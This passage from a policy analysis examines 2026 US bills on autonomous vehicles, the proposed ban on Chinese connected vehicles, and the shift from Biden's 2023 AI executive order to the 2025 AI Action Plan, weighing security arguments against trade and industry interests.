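Latta and Dingell released a draft in January 2026, and Latta introduced a revised text on February 5. Three days later Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade, had a replacement ready, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026).

| | January draft | Introduced text | Bilirakis substitute |
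|---|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer must argue | The system "meets the needs for motor vehicle safety" | It poses no "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury | It "meets the need for motor vehicle safety" |
| Account of safety management, software updates and monitoring in use | Optional | Not mentioned | Optional |
| A police report makes a crash reportable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for crash reports, whichever is later | 20 days after the crash, or 7 after the company learns of it | 30 days, or 10 | 30 days, or 10 |
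| Switching off human controls while the computer drives | Allowed if a person can quickly regain control | Allowed | Allowed if a person can quickly regain control |
| State law expressly protected | Rules identical to federal ones, and common-law liability | Also traffic, registration, inspection, congestion, insurance, consumer, environmental, sales and repair laws | As introduced, but with dealer franchise laws instead of general sales and repair laws, and some powers over vehicle operation |
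| Limit on exempt vehicles | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The bill's main new duty for manufacturers is to write a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A manufacturer would have to describe the system's hardware and software, the conditions it can drive in, the hazards its engineers analyzed and the standard they used to judge the results. It would also have to explain how the vehicle detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, obeys local traffic law and resists hacking. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to turn this duty into a federal safety standard.

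The three versions of the safety test are nearly equivalent, because existing law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, death and injury. Under all three, the manufacturer judges its own safety case and gives it to NHTSA only on request. Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, objected that companies could deploy vehicles commercially without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities" (Brooks (2026)). A safety case would still contain much more than the letters and reports that Congress considered in 2017, and an investigator could request it after a crash.

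The bill would also create a national repository of crash data. Companies would report deaths, injuries that send someone to the hospital, airbag deployments, collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and crashes in which a vehicle has to be towed. Every quarter they would also report how many miles their vehicles had driven autonomously. This would be an improvement, because calculating a crash rate requires knowing the mileage. The mileage requirement would expire after five years unless NHTSA extended it, and the bill as introduced did not include the option to extend.

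However, the repository would replace a stricter reporting requirement. NHTSA has collected crash reports under an order it issued in 2021, and since June 2025 companies have had five days to report a serious crash. The bill would end that order for self-driving vehicles once the new rule applied. A company that learned of a fatal crash on the day it happened would then have 30 days to report it instead of five. The bill would also forbid states to require their own crash reports, though they could see the federal data, subject to rules protecting confidential business information.

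The exemption limit, which was so important in 2017, does not appear in any version. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) places changes to exemptions in a separate bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), sponsored by the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that a Guthrie draft would have raised the limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. Peters, Fischer and Little's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports no major provisions on self-driving vehicles in H.R. 7389 after the full committee approved it, which suggests that the increase had been removed or reduced.

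Latta's bill would achieve part of the same goal differently. If a driverless vehicle let its passengers order a safe stop and then get out, federal standards could not require it to have a steering wheel, pedals or other equipment that only a human driver uses. A company could build any number of these vehicles without an exemption, unless the design broke some other standard. Until Congress acts, companies have to use the existing exemption process. Bode (2026) reports in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* that in the summer of 2026 Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, won approval through that process, while Tesla put its Cybercab on the streets of Austin without an exemption and NHTSA opened an investigation.

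### What states would lose

The preemption clause bars states from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the manufacture, sale or import of a self-driving vehicle if the manufacturer has developed a safety case for it. A company could therefore override a state ban by completing a safety case that no official had read. Consumer and safety groups called the clause "vague and incredibly broad" in *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026).

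It is still narrower than the 2017 clause on design, construction and performance, because it covers only sales bans and crash reports. It is much less clear whether a state could still require a permit to operate robotaxis, as California does. The Bilirakis substitute would protect state powers over vehicle operation, but only those "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the system. Regulators usually restrict a robotaxi because of how it drives, so a court would have to decide whether the restriction was related to the system's design, construction or performance.

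Under all three versions, compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". This clause seems meant to satisfy the trial lawyers who helped stop the Senate bill in 2018. But the existing vehicle safety statute contains the same phrase, and the Supreme Court still held that federal law preempted the claims in *Geier*. None of the versions limits forced arbitration, which the lawyers also objected to.

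Car dealers did better, because the substitute protects dealer franchise laws in two places. Those laws include state bans on manufacturers selling directly to customers, as Tesla does. The protection does nothing for road safety or competition with China, and in Yandle's terms the dealers were bootleggers who got what they wanted.

### The 12-11 vote

On February 10 the subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against. The other 11 vehicle bills on the agenda passed by voice vote, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. In 2017 the committee unanimously approved a text that Dingell and Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored jointly with Latta, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill*. Schakowsky, who was the senior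 Democrat on the subcommittee by 2026, voted against the 2026 bill.

Dingell had helped write the January draft, but she withdrew her sponsorship, and Latta introduced the bill under his name alone. Her change of position is the most useful evidence because of her role in the draft. Smart Cities Dive attributes the votes against the bill to preemption and weak data reporting. Dingell said during the session that safety was "of the utmost importance" and that she still expected a bipartisan law. Her prepared statement does not discuss Latta's bill, so her exact reason has to be inferred.

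Between January and the vote, the list of state powers protected from preemption grew, which brought that clause closer to the Democrats' position, but the crash reporting provisions moved away from it. The introduced text gave companies longer to report and covered fewer crashes, and the substitute restored the police-report trigger but kept the longer deadlines. If the text changed Dingell's mind, the reporting provisions are the more likely cause. She may also have been responding to outside pressure, since she had said in January that some stakeholders were still concerned. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes an industry group that includes Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, pushing for the bill against resistance from unions.

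The China argument cannot explain these changes, because it stayed the same. The purpose clause is identical in all three versions. The argument also failed to keep the old alliance together. In the terms of securitization theory, Dingell accepted that there was a threat but not the proposed measure, and her party voted with her. When Guthrie agreed that the bill needed more time, he mentioned a deadline of September 30, when the federal highway law would expire, because he hoped to attach the bill to the next highway law.

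By contrast, the full committee approved H.R. 7389 by 48-1, according to CongressDocket. The bill included a ban on importing vehicles from manufacturers "controlled by a foreign adversary", according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*. It also covered recalls, repairs and many other subjects, so the vote does not measure support for the ban alone. Still, Democrats who would not override state law to compete with China voted for a bill that would keep out Chinese manufacturers.

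### Driverless trucks in the highway bill

Another House committee was meanwhile writing rules for driverless trucks. In May 2026 Sam Graves, a Missouri Republican, and Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, introduced the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), which would authorize $580 billion for roads, bridges, transit and rail over five years (NACo (2026)). It contains the first federal framework for self-driving commercial vehicles, which the 2017 House bill had left out at the Teamsters' request. Peters and her colleagues list its main safety provisions:

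- **Safety case.** The Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard under which manufacturers must show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one.
- **Incident reports.** The department would put into regulation the reporting that NHTSA's current order requires.
- **People on board.** A human operator would have to ride in any vehicle carrying mainly children, such as a school bus, or hazardous materials in quantities that require warning placards. A truck that relies on a person to take over would need a licensed driver in the driver's seat.
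- **Remote staff.** Remote drivers, fallback drivers and dispatchers of driverless trucks would have to be in the United States. Drivers would need the right licenses, and time spent monitoring a truck would count toward the legal limit on driving hours.

The truck bill's duties are stronger than those in Latta's bill, which would let a manufacturer argue that a car is safe enough and would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a slower reporting requirement. The truck bill would use human drivers as the benchmark for its safety standard and make the existing reporting requirement permanent. Unions, safety advocates, police and insurers would also sit with industry on a committee recommending further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker may oversee.

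The truck bill would leave preemption largely unchanged. Federal law already overrides many state rules on the safety of commercial vehicles, and the bill would confirm that this applies to self-driving ones too. States would lose much less authority than under Latta's bill, which probably made the truck rules easier for Democrats to accept.

The requirement for American remote staff appeals both to people worried about foreign access to heavy trucks and to unions worried about jobs going abroad. The bill also bars the department and recipients of its funds from buying lidar, a laser sensor that many self-driving vehicles use, from countries of concern. In both clauses, the security argument would lead to more restrictions on companies, not fewer.

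The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill 62-2 on May 22, with one member of each party voting against it. Members were mainly voting for transportation spending, so the result is weak evidence of support for the truck rules. Not everyone considered those rules strict. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that safety advocates said the bill would weaken truck safety standards and prepare the way for a rapid rollout of untested vehicles.

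Neither bill has become law. Peters and colleagues title their article as if the House had passed the truck framework, but they describe a committee vote. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, points out that as of November 6 the full House had neither debated nor voted on the BUILD America 250 Act and had fewer than 20 working days left before a new Congress. Latta's bill is still in the full Energy and Commerce Committee, whose leaders said in June that they wanted to include it in the final highway package. Both bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first. The truck rules have better prospects after that, because Democrats won the House in November and Larsen, the likely next chair of the transportation committee, has said he will not start from scratch.

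### Waymo's record as evidence

The industry cites safety and uniform rules as much as competition with China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record* (2026) supported Latta's draft as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Tesla and Honda also asked for a national framework. Supporters add that most crashes involve human error, so each year of delay leads to deaths that self-driving vehicles would have prevented.

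Waymo has the best evidence for this. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, it found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. A difference that large over that distance is unlikely to be luck. The analysis is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to produce only about three over the same distance.

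The result also applies only to Waymo, while the bill would cover every manufacturer, including one selling its first self-driving car. A safety case that nobody has to review offers little protection if a company has less capable engineers. Waymo achieved its record under existing state permits and federal crash reporting. By November it was giving more than half a million rides a week, so state rules had not prevented it from growing, though they may have slowed its entry into some cities. Supporters of the bill seldom explained how much those rules delayed the United States in a race with China, where robotaxi companies also need permits from individual cities.

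Critics could point to different failures. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes complaints about traffic jams on July 4 and cars that malfunctioned during a power outage. On November 11, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

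The freeway incidents are consistent with Waymo's injury figures, because a car that rarely crashes can still drive badly around police and road crews. But they expose a gap in Latta's bill, whose repository would collect only crash reports. Waymo would not have had to report any of the events that led to the ban. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had raised this problem in January, when she asked for more data on unexpected stoppages and how they affect emergency crews. It is also uncertain whether California could have imposed the ban if the bill had been law. The substitute protects states' authority to regulate operation but not how the system performs, and the ban restricted operation for a reason closely related to performance.

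Unions made a separate case about jobs. The transportation department of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked for a "worker-centered regulatory framework" and warned that driverless trucks could reduce wages and job security, according to TeslaMagz. The National Governors Association was concerned about state authority. These groups had different concerns, but they could all oppose a bill that took power from the states and left the main safety judgment to manufacturers.

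The Trump administration had promised to remove barriers to win a race with China, but it too was responding to the incidents. In July it was working on new safety requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

A coalition of carmakers, robotaxi companies, business groups and House Republicans backed Latta's bill, with support from the Transportation Department. They argued that national rules would save lives, end a patchwork of state laws and keep the United States ahead of China. Unions, safety groups, governors and Democrats opposed the bill. The version put to a vote kept the new duty to write a safety case but had weaker crash-reporting rules than the first draft, and the truck bill added stricter duties. Neither bill has passed, so existing state laws, the federal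 crash-reporting order and the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles remain in place. The China argument helped to put self-driving vehicles back on the agenda, but it does not explain the changes in the text, and it did not persuade Democrats to override state law.

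## The ban on Chinese connected vehicles

Three months after voting against the SELF DRIVE Act, Debbie Dingell joined John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, in introducing a bill to keep Chinese cars out of the American market.

### Spying and sabotage

A connected vehicle exchanges data wirelessly with outside networks or devices, for example through a cellular modem, Wi-Fi or a satellite link. Nearly every new car is one. The connection lets drivers unlock their cars by phone and manufacturers update software remotely. Supporters of a ban fear that the Chinese government could order a manufacturer to misuse this connection.

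One feared harm is data collection, because cars record where they go and many carry cameras and microphones. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who once worked for the CIA, called a Chinese car "a driving spy machine on wheels" (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026, *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*). The other feared harm is remote interference. The Trucker, a trade publication, gives the example of a software update that hides a command to shut the vehicle down.

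Remote interference is technically possible. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that Yutong could reach the battery and power controls over the mobile network and could in theory stop the bus. The bus is closer to what the senators fear, because Yutong had this access by design, whereas the Jeep had a flaw that any skilled hacker could use. Both were tests, and no Chinese carmaker is publicly known to have disabled customers' vehicles on Beijing's orders.

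Chinese and American manufacturers both collect data from their cars. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling drivers' location and driving data without proper consent. The better argument for singling out Chinese companies is that a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, which gives the Chinese government a legal basis to demand whatever data their cars record.

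### The January 2025 rule

The Commerce Department acted on these fears in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It relied on Executive Order 13873, in which President Trump had declared a national emergency in 2019 over foreign adversaries' exploitation of communications technology. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives a president who declares such an emergency broad power to block foreign transactions. The use of emergency powers makes this a much fuller case of securitization than the oil campaign, in which SAFE asked only for ordinary legislation.

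The rule covers vehicles under 10,001 pounds and technology linked to China or Russia, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). It has three main prohibitions:

- **Software.** From model year 2027, cars may not contain Chinese or Russian software that runs their wireless connections or automated driving systems.
- **Hardware.** From model year 2030, the ban extends to parts for the wireless connection, such as modems. For parts without a model year, it begins on January 1, 2029. It does not cover hardware used only for automated driving, such as lidar.
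- **Manufacturers.** From model year 2027, companies under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even cars they build there, unless the department authorizes it.

The weight limit leaves out most buses and heavy trucks, including buses like the one Ruter tested.

The department has considerable discretion over authorizations. Nedelea, in *The U.S. Let Volvo Keep Selling Cars. Polestar Got A No*, compares two brands linked to the Chinese carmaker Geely. The Volvo EX90 and the Polestar 3 are built on the same assembly line in South Carolina, share much of their hardware and, according to Polestar, run the same software. The department let Volvo keep selling cars but refused Polestar permission to sell its 2027 models. The technology alone can't easily explain the different decisions, though the department may have had good reasons that it did not publish.

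### From rule to bill

The rule and a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars already keep brands such as BYD out of the country. But a later administration could repeal the rule, and Trump's support for the ban was uncertain. In January 2026 he told the Detroit Economic Club, "Let China come in," as long as Chinese companies built factories and hired Americans. In September he again said he would not oppose such factories.

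Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican and former car dealer, introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act with Slotkin on April 29. Moolenaar and Dingell introduced an identical House bill on May 11, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026). The text has changed since then.

| | 2025 rule | Bill as introduced | December agreement |
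|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The same four |
| Chinese ownership that bars a manufacturer | No fixed share | More than 15% | 20% or more through 2029, then 15% or more |
| Start of software ban | Model year 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Model year 2027 |
| Start of hardware ban | Generally model year 2030 | January 1, 2030 | January 1, 2030 |
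| End date | None | None | After 15 years, unless the Commerce Department extends it |

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 22, and Moreno's office called the vote unanimous. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, supported the bill at that stage but warned that it would not pass the full Senate without changes, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). He objected most to the 15% ownership test, because Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz. The company has plants in Alabama and South Carolina and sold more than 343,000 vehicles in the United States in 2025, according to Kalmowitz (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz Could Have Until 2030 To Comply With Chinese Ownership Regulations*.

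Cruz offered an amendment to replace the fixed percentage with the multi-factor review that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States uses for foreign stakes in American companies. He withdrew it after Moreno replied that the percentage test would not apply until 2030 and that companies could seek waivers.

In September Moreno tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent while President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was the only senator to object, arguing that the bill could unfairly ban Mercedes-Benz. On September 30 the sponsors postponed the effort until after the midterm elections.

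The four sponsors announced an agreement between the chambers on December 2. The Chinese carmaker BAIC and Geely's chair, Li Shufu, each own just under 10% of Mercedes-Benz, so their combined stake falls just below the new 20% limit. From 2030, Mercedes-Benz would need a waiver or less Chinese investment. It now supports the bill, according to Claims Journal's *Mercedes-Benz, UAW Back Revised Legislation to Ban Chinese Vehicles in US* (2026). The new limit is the result of bargaining, since nobody has shown that a company becomes a security threat when Chinese ownership rises from 19% to 20%.

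Neither chamber had voted on the bill by December 5. The House had scheduled it for the week of December 7 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Its Senate sponsors still hoped to pass it by unanimous consent and doubted only Paul's vote.

### Security reasons and trade reasons

The coalition includes groups that disagreed about self-driving cars. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Teamsters, the Machinists and the Steelworkers support the ban, and so does MEMA, the suppliers' association that signed the 2017 letter with SAFE. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, asked Congress in September to make it permanent. China hawks such as Moolenaar want to limit Beijing's influence in general. The four sponsors of the agreement come from Michigan or Ohio, where many voters make cars or car parts.

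Most of these allies have an obvious interest in keeping out cheaper competitors. Chinese manufacturers supplied 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide in 2025. Chinese brands took 14.6% of the European market in September 2026, up from 10.7% in the second quarter, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. Car dealers are more ambivalent, perhaps because they could make money selling Chinese brands. Their national association supports the bill's "policy goals", but in September Moreno was still working to ease dealers' concerns.

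The sponsors make both security and industrial arguments, often in the same speech. Moreno told the committee that a foreign government's ability to control steering and brakes was "an intolerable national security risk". He also said that the country would not "commit industrial suicide", as Li (2026) reports in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*. Dingell's statement on the December agreement, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), is about subsidies, forced labor and jobs and does not mention spying. The UAW called the bill "a matter of existential urgency", using the language of securitization to describe a threat to an industry and its workers.

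The clauses of the bill are better evidence than the speeches. The rule needed a security justification because the department was using emergency powers, and it stayed fairly close to wireless connections and automated driving. Congress can regulate foreign trade for any reason it likes, and the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) as introduced goes further in several ways that data and sabotage do not easily explain:

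- It bans a car made or designed in China even if someone removes the connected parts before sale. A security official could reply that hidden parts are hard to find and that an owner could reinstall the others, but the clause also keeps out a car that is cheap and harmless.
- Its definition of connected hardware includes air bags and seat belts, which do not send data anywhere.
- To authorize an exception, the department must find no risk to "the integrity of the industrial base". A manufacturer could prove that its cars were secure and still lose on economic grounds.

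A dispute over batteries came close to testing which reason mattered more. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, proposed replacing the bill's definition of hardware with the narrower one in the Commerce Department's rule, which would have exempted battery management systems. Cruz supported the amendment, arguing that restricting wireless communication with the battery would be enough to address the threat. The committee rejected it 19 to 9. Moreno said the danger of someone igniting battery packs remotely was too great, and he may have believed it. But Cruz said the broad definition would force manufacturers to buy General Motors batteries, which the company and its partner make in Michigan and Ohio. Duckworth had a local interest too, because Rivian builds its electric vehicles in Illinois.

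### What the ban does for safety

The ban is a safety provision because it requires companies to prevent a particular kind of harm. If a hostile government disabled thousands of cars at highway speed, many people would die. The bill also covers any machine-learning model that controls an automated driving system, so an American robotaxi company could not use a Chinese driving model.

The bill does not address ordinary crashes, however. Manufacturers would file a "declaration of conformity" certifying that their vehicles and connected hardware did not fall under the ban. They would not have to show how well the software drives, and a car with poor automatic braking could pass as long as no prohibited country or company had supplied its technology. The bill does not require crash tests, a safety case or crash reporting. A car with a security flaw like the Jeep's would comply. General Motors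 could also keep collecting drivers' data, subject to other laws.

The bill's air bag clause comes closest to crash protection. NHTSA has warned since 2024 about substandard replacement inflators, some of them Chinese, that killed drivers in crashes. But the bill would ban Chinese inflators regardless of quality and leave substandard ones from other countries to existing law.

The ban's enforcement powers are much stronger than anything in the self-driving bills. The minimum penalty is $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The Commerce Department could rely on classified evidence that it shows to a judge but not to the company.

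### Cost, choice and protection

The Congressional Budget Office could not determine what the Senate version would cost companies, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). Cruz put the extra cost of the General Motors batteries at about $5,000 per vehicle. Moreno replied that the hardware restrictions would not begin until 2030, which gives companies time to find other suppliers. The extra time should reduce the cost, but new suppliers may still charge more than Chinese ones.

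Consumers would also lose the chance to buy well-equipped, inexpensive cars that are popular in Mexico and have started to sell in Canada. Moreno's office responds in its one-page summary, *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), that subsidies make these prices artificially low and that the cars crush local industries. Moreno has also warned that owners could lose their warranties and access to spare parts if a Chinese company failed. These long-term concerns are reasonable, but a buyer who needs a cheap car now would get nothing in return.

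Stumpf raises the objection that the ban would shelter American carmakers from some of the world's toughest competition for 15 years. Supporters reply that companies cannot compete fairly with a state that subsidizes their rivals. But governments normally respond to subsidies with tariffs, and the United States already has a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. The case for a complete ban therefore depends more on the security argument.

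That argument is strongest for software. A government could let Chinese cars in and inspect their code, but the manufacturer could change the code in the next update, so one inspection would not protect anyone for long. This is a good reason to care who controls the updates, but it does not justify banning parts that contain no software, such as seat belts.

The coalition included carmakers, suppliers, unions, China hawks and members of Congress from car-making states. They argued that Chinese cars could spy on Americans or let Beijing disable vehicles, and that subsidized imports would destroy American jobs. The 2025 rule added restrictions to prevent spying and remote interference, and the 2026 bill would extend them. Both leave the rules on crashes and automated driving performance unchanged. The security argument explains the rule well, because the Commerce Department needed a security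 justification to act. It explains less of the bill. Trade interests better explain the bill's broader hardware ban, and Mercedes-Benz's position better explains the revised ownership test.

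## White House AI policy from the 2023 order to the 2025 Action Plan

In his 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to obtain information from American AI companies. Congress passed the act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and it lets a president demand information about industries that matter to national defense. It also lets a president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and pay companies to expand production, but Biden did not use those powers for AI developers.

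### Safety reports as defense information

Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

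It is hard to know what a model can do before someone trains it, so the order set an interim threshold based on computation. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Developers had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
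- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behavior, and what the company did about them

Owners also had to report the location and power of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform the 10^26 operations that defined a covered model. Training runs usually achieve less than half of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore know about any cluster powerful enough to train a covered model in a few weeks.

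The 2023 order neither let the government block a model nor required companies to run particular tests. Until federal guidance on testing existed, companies had to report only the red-team tests they had chosen to conduct, on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that ran few tests would have had little to report.

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require companies to report each quarter any large training runs planned for the next six months and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would average about 333 hours each, a small burden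 for a firm that can afford a computing cluster large enough to be covered.

The department justified the reporting requirements as defense planning. Military suppliers were building AI into aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know which models were available, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use similar models to develop weapons. This argument is convincing for a model that might go into a missile launcher, but less so for a consumer chatbot. Critics said that Congress had not passed the law, which deals with industrial mobilization, so that the department could supervise software testing. A permanent reporting system does go further than an occasional industry survey, but no court decided whether the law allowed it.

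Biden's 2023 order also relied on another security law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Under that law, it directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computing power to train large models. The same law supports the rule on Chinese cars.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not finalized its reporting rule, so developers' duty to report ended with nothing to replace it. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the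 new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

The new order lists national security as one purpose of AI dominance, after human flourishing and economic competitiveness. But security was probably not why Trump revoked Biden's order. Republicans had already promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump's advisers later emphasized competition with China much more.

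Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor, objects that a lead gained this way does not last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. However, supporters of speed could use the same figures to argue that the United States has no time to lose. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental rules. The hardest objection for supporters of deregulation to answer is that some threats do not depend on which country is ahead, since a terrorist who uses an American model to make a pathogen benefits from American progress.

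### What the Action Plan kept

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23. It opens with a quotation from Trump calling technological dominance "a national security imperative", but many of its recommendations concern safety (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, a copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). Several of these assign work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

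| Subject | 2023 order | 2025 plan | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on training, security and safety tests | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Social harms | Equity and civil rights are a guiding principle | NIST should remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guide to AI risks | Dropped |
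| Government tests for weapons and cyber risks | Agencies build tests and write guidance | CAISI tests models in partnership with developers | Kept |
| Screening of DNA orders | A condition of federal research funding, relying on suppliers' own statements | The same condition, with customer checks and enforcement | Strengthened |
| Interpretability and control research | No dedicated program | A program led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | Newly added |
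| Tests of Chinese models | None | Checks for hidden backdoors, censorship and propaganda | Newly added |
| Response to AI failures | Mainly in health care | Federal cyber incident plans should cover AI | Newly added |

Companies that make DNA can screen orders by checking whether a requested sequence could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. Biden's order relied on suppliers to state that they did this. The Trump administration's plan proposed a stricter safety provision, which would replace voluntary statements with enforcement, require suppliers to verify their customers, and help them share data about suspicious ones.

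Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The 2025 Action Plan says that developers often cannot explain a model's output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense or wherever "lives are at stake". AI safety researchers had asked for this research for years because they worry about losing control of AI, while the plan supports it because the military needs to be able to rely on its weapons.

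The table is a fairly good test of the security argument. The new administration kept or expanded the work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and Chinese models, which had a security justification. It dropped the work on discrimination and misinformation, for which it accepted no security justification. But Trump also revoked the duty to report safety tests, even though it had a security justification. Unlike most of the surviving items, that duty bound AI developers. The plan's tests depend on developers' cooperation, and its one strict requirement applies to researchers who receive federal money and the companies that sell them DNA.

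Most of the items that survived are not safety provisions in the strict sense, because they assign work to agencies and leave developers free to decline. The plan is also a list of recommendations, which agencies can carry out slowly or not at all.

Some of the Action Plan's other recommendations would weaken existing oversight. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, would review investigations begun under Biden and try to change past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, although the plan also accepted "prudent" state laws. Trump went further against state laws in an executive order in December 2025.

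### Electricity becomes a security argument

One of the plan's three parts covers infrastructure. It argues that AI needs data centers, data centers need electricity, and China is building power plants much faster than the United States. By this reasoning, a country that cannot power its data centers will lose the AI race, so permits and environmental reviews become a security problem. Like SAFE's argument about self-driving cars and oil, this one fails if any step is wrong.

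Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity. It expected them to use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom, and a utility that plans for the wrong number will either run short of power or charge its customers for plants nobody needs.

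The plan's comparison with China is less accurate. It states that American energy capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s", but American electricity generation has nearly doubled since 1980, although it barely grew between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s. China did generate more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024.

In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers, on the condition that developers supply enough clean power. Six days later Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly because of the power that new technologies would need. The Interior Department then used the emergency to shorten environmental reviews of energy projects on federal land. A basic review would take about 14 days instead of up to a year, and a full environmental impact statement would take about 28 days instead of two years. In May the Energy Department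 used separate emergency powers to keep a coal plant in Michigan open, eight days before its planned closure.

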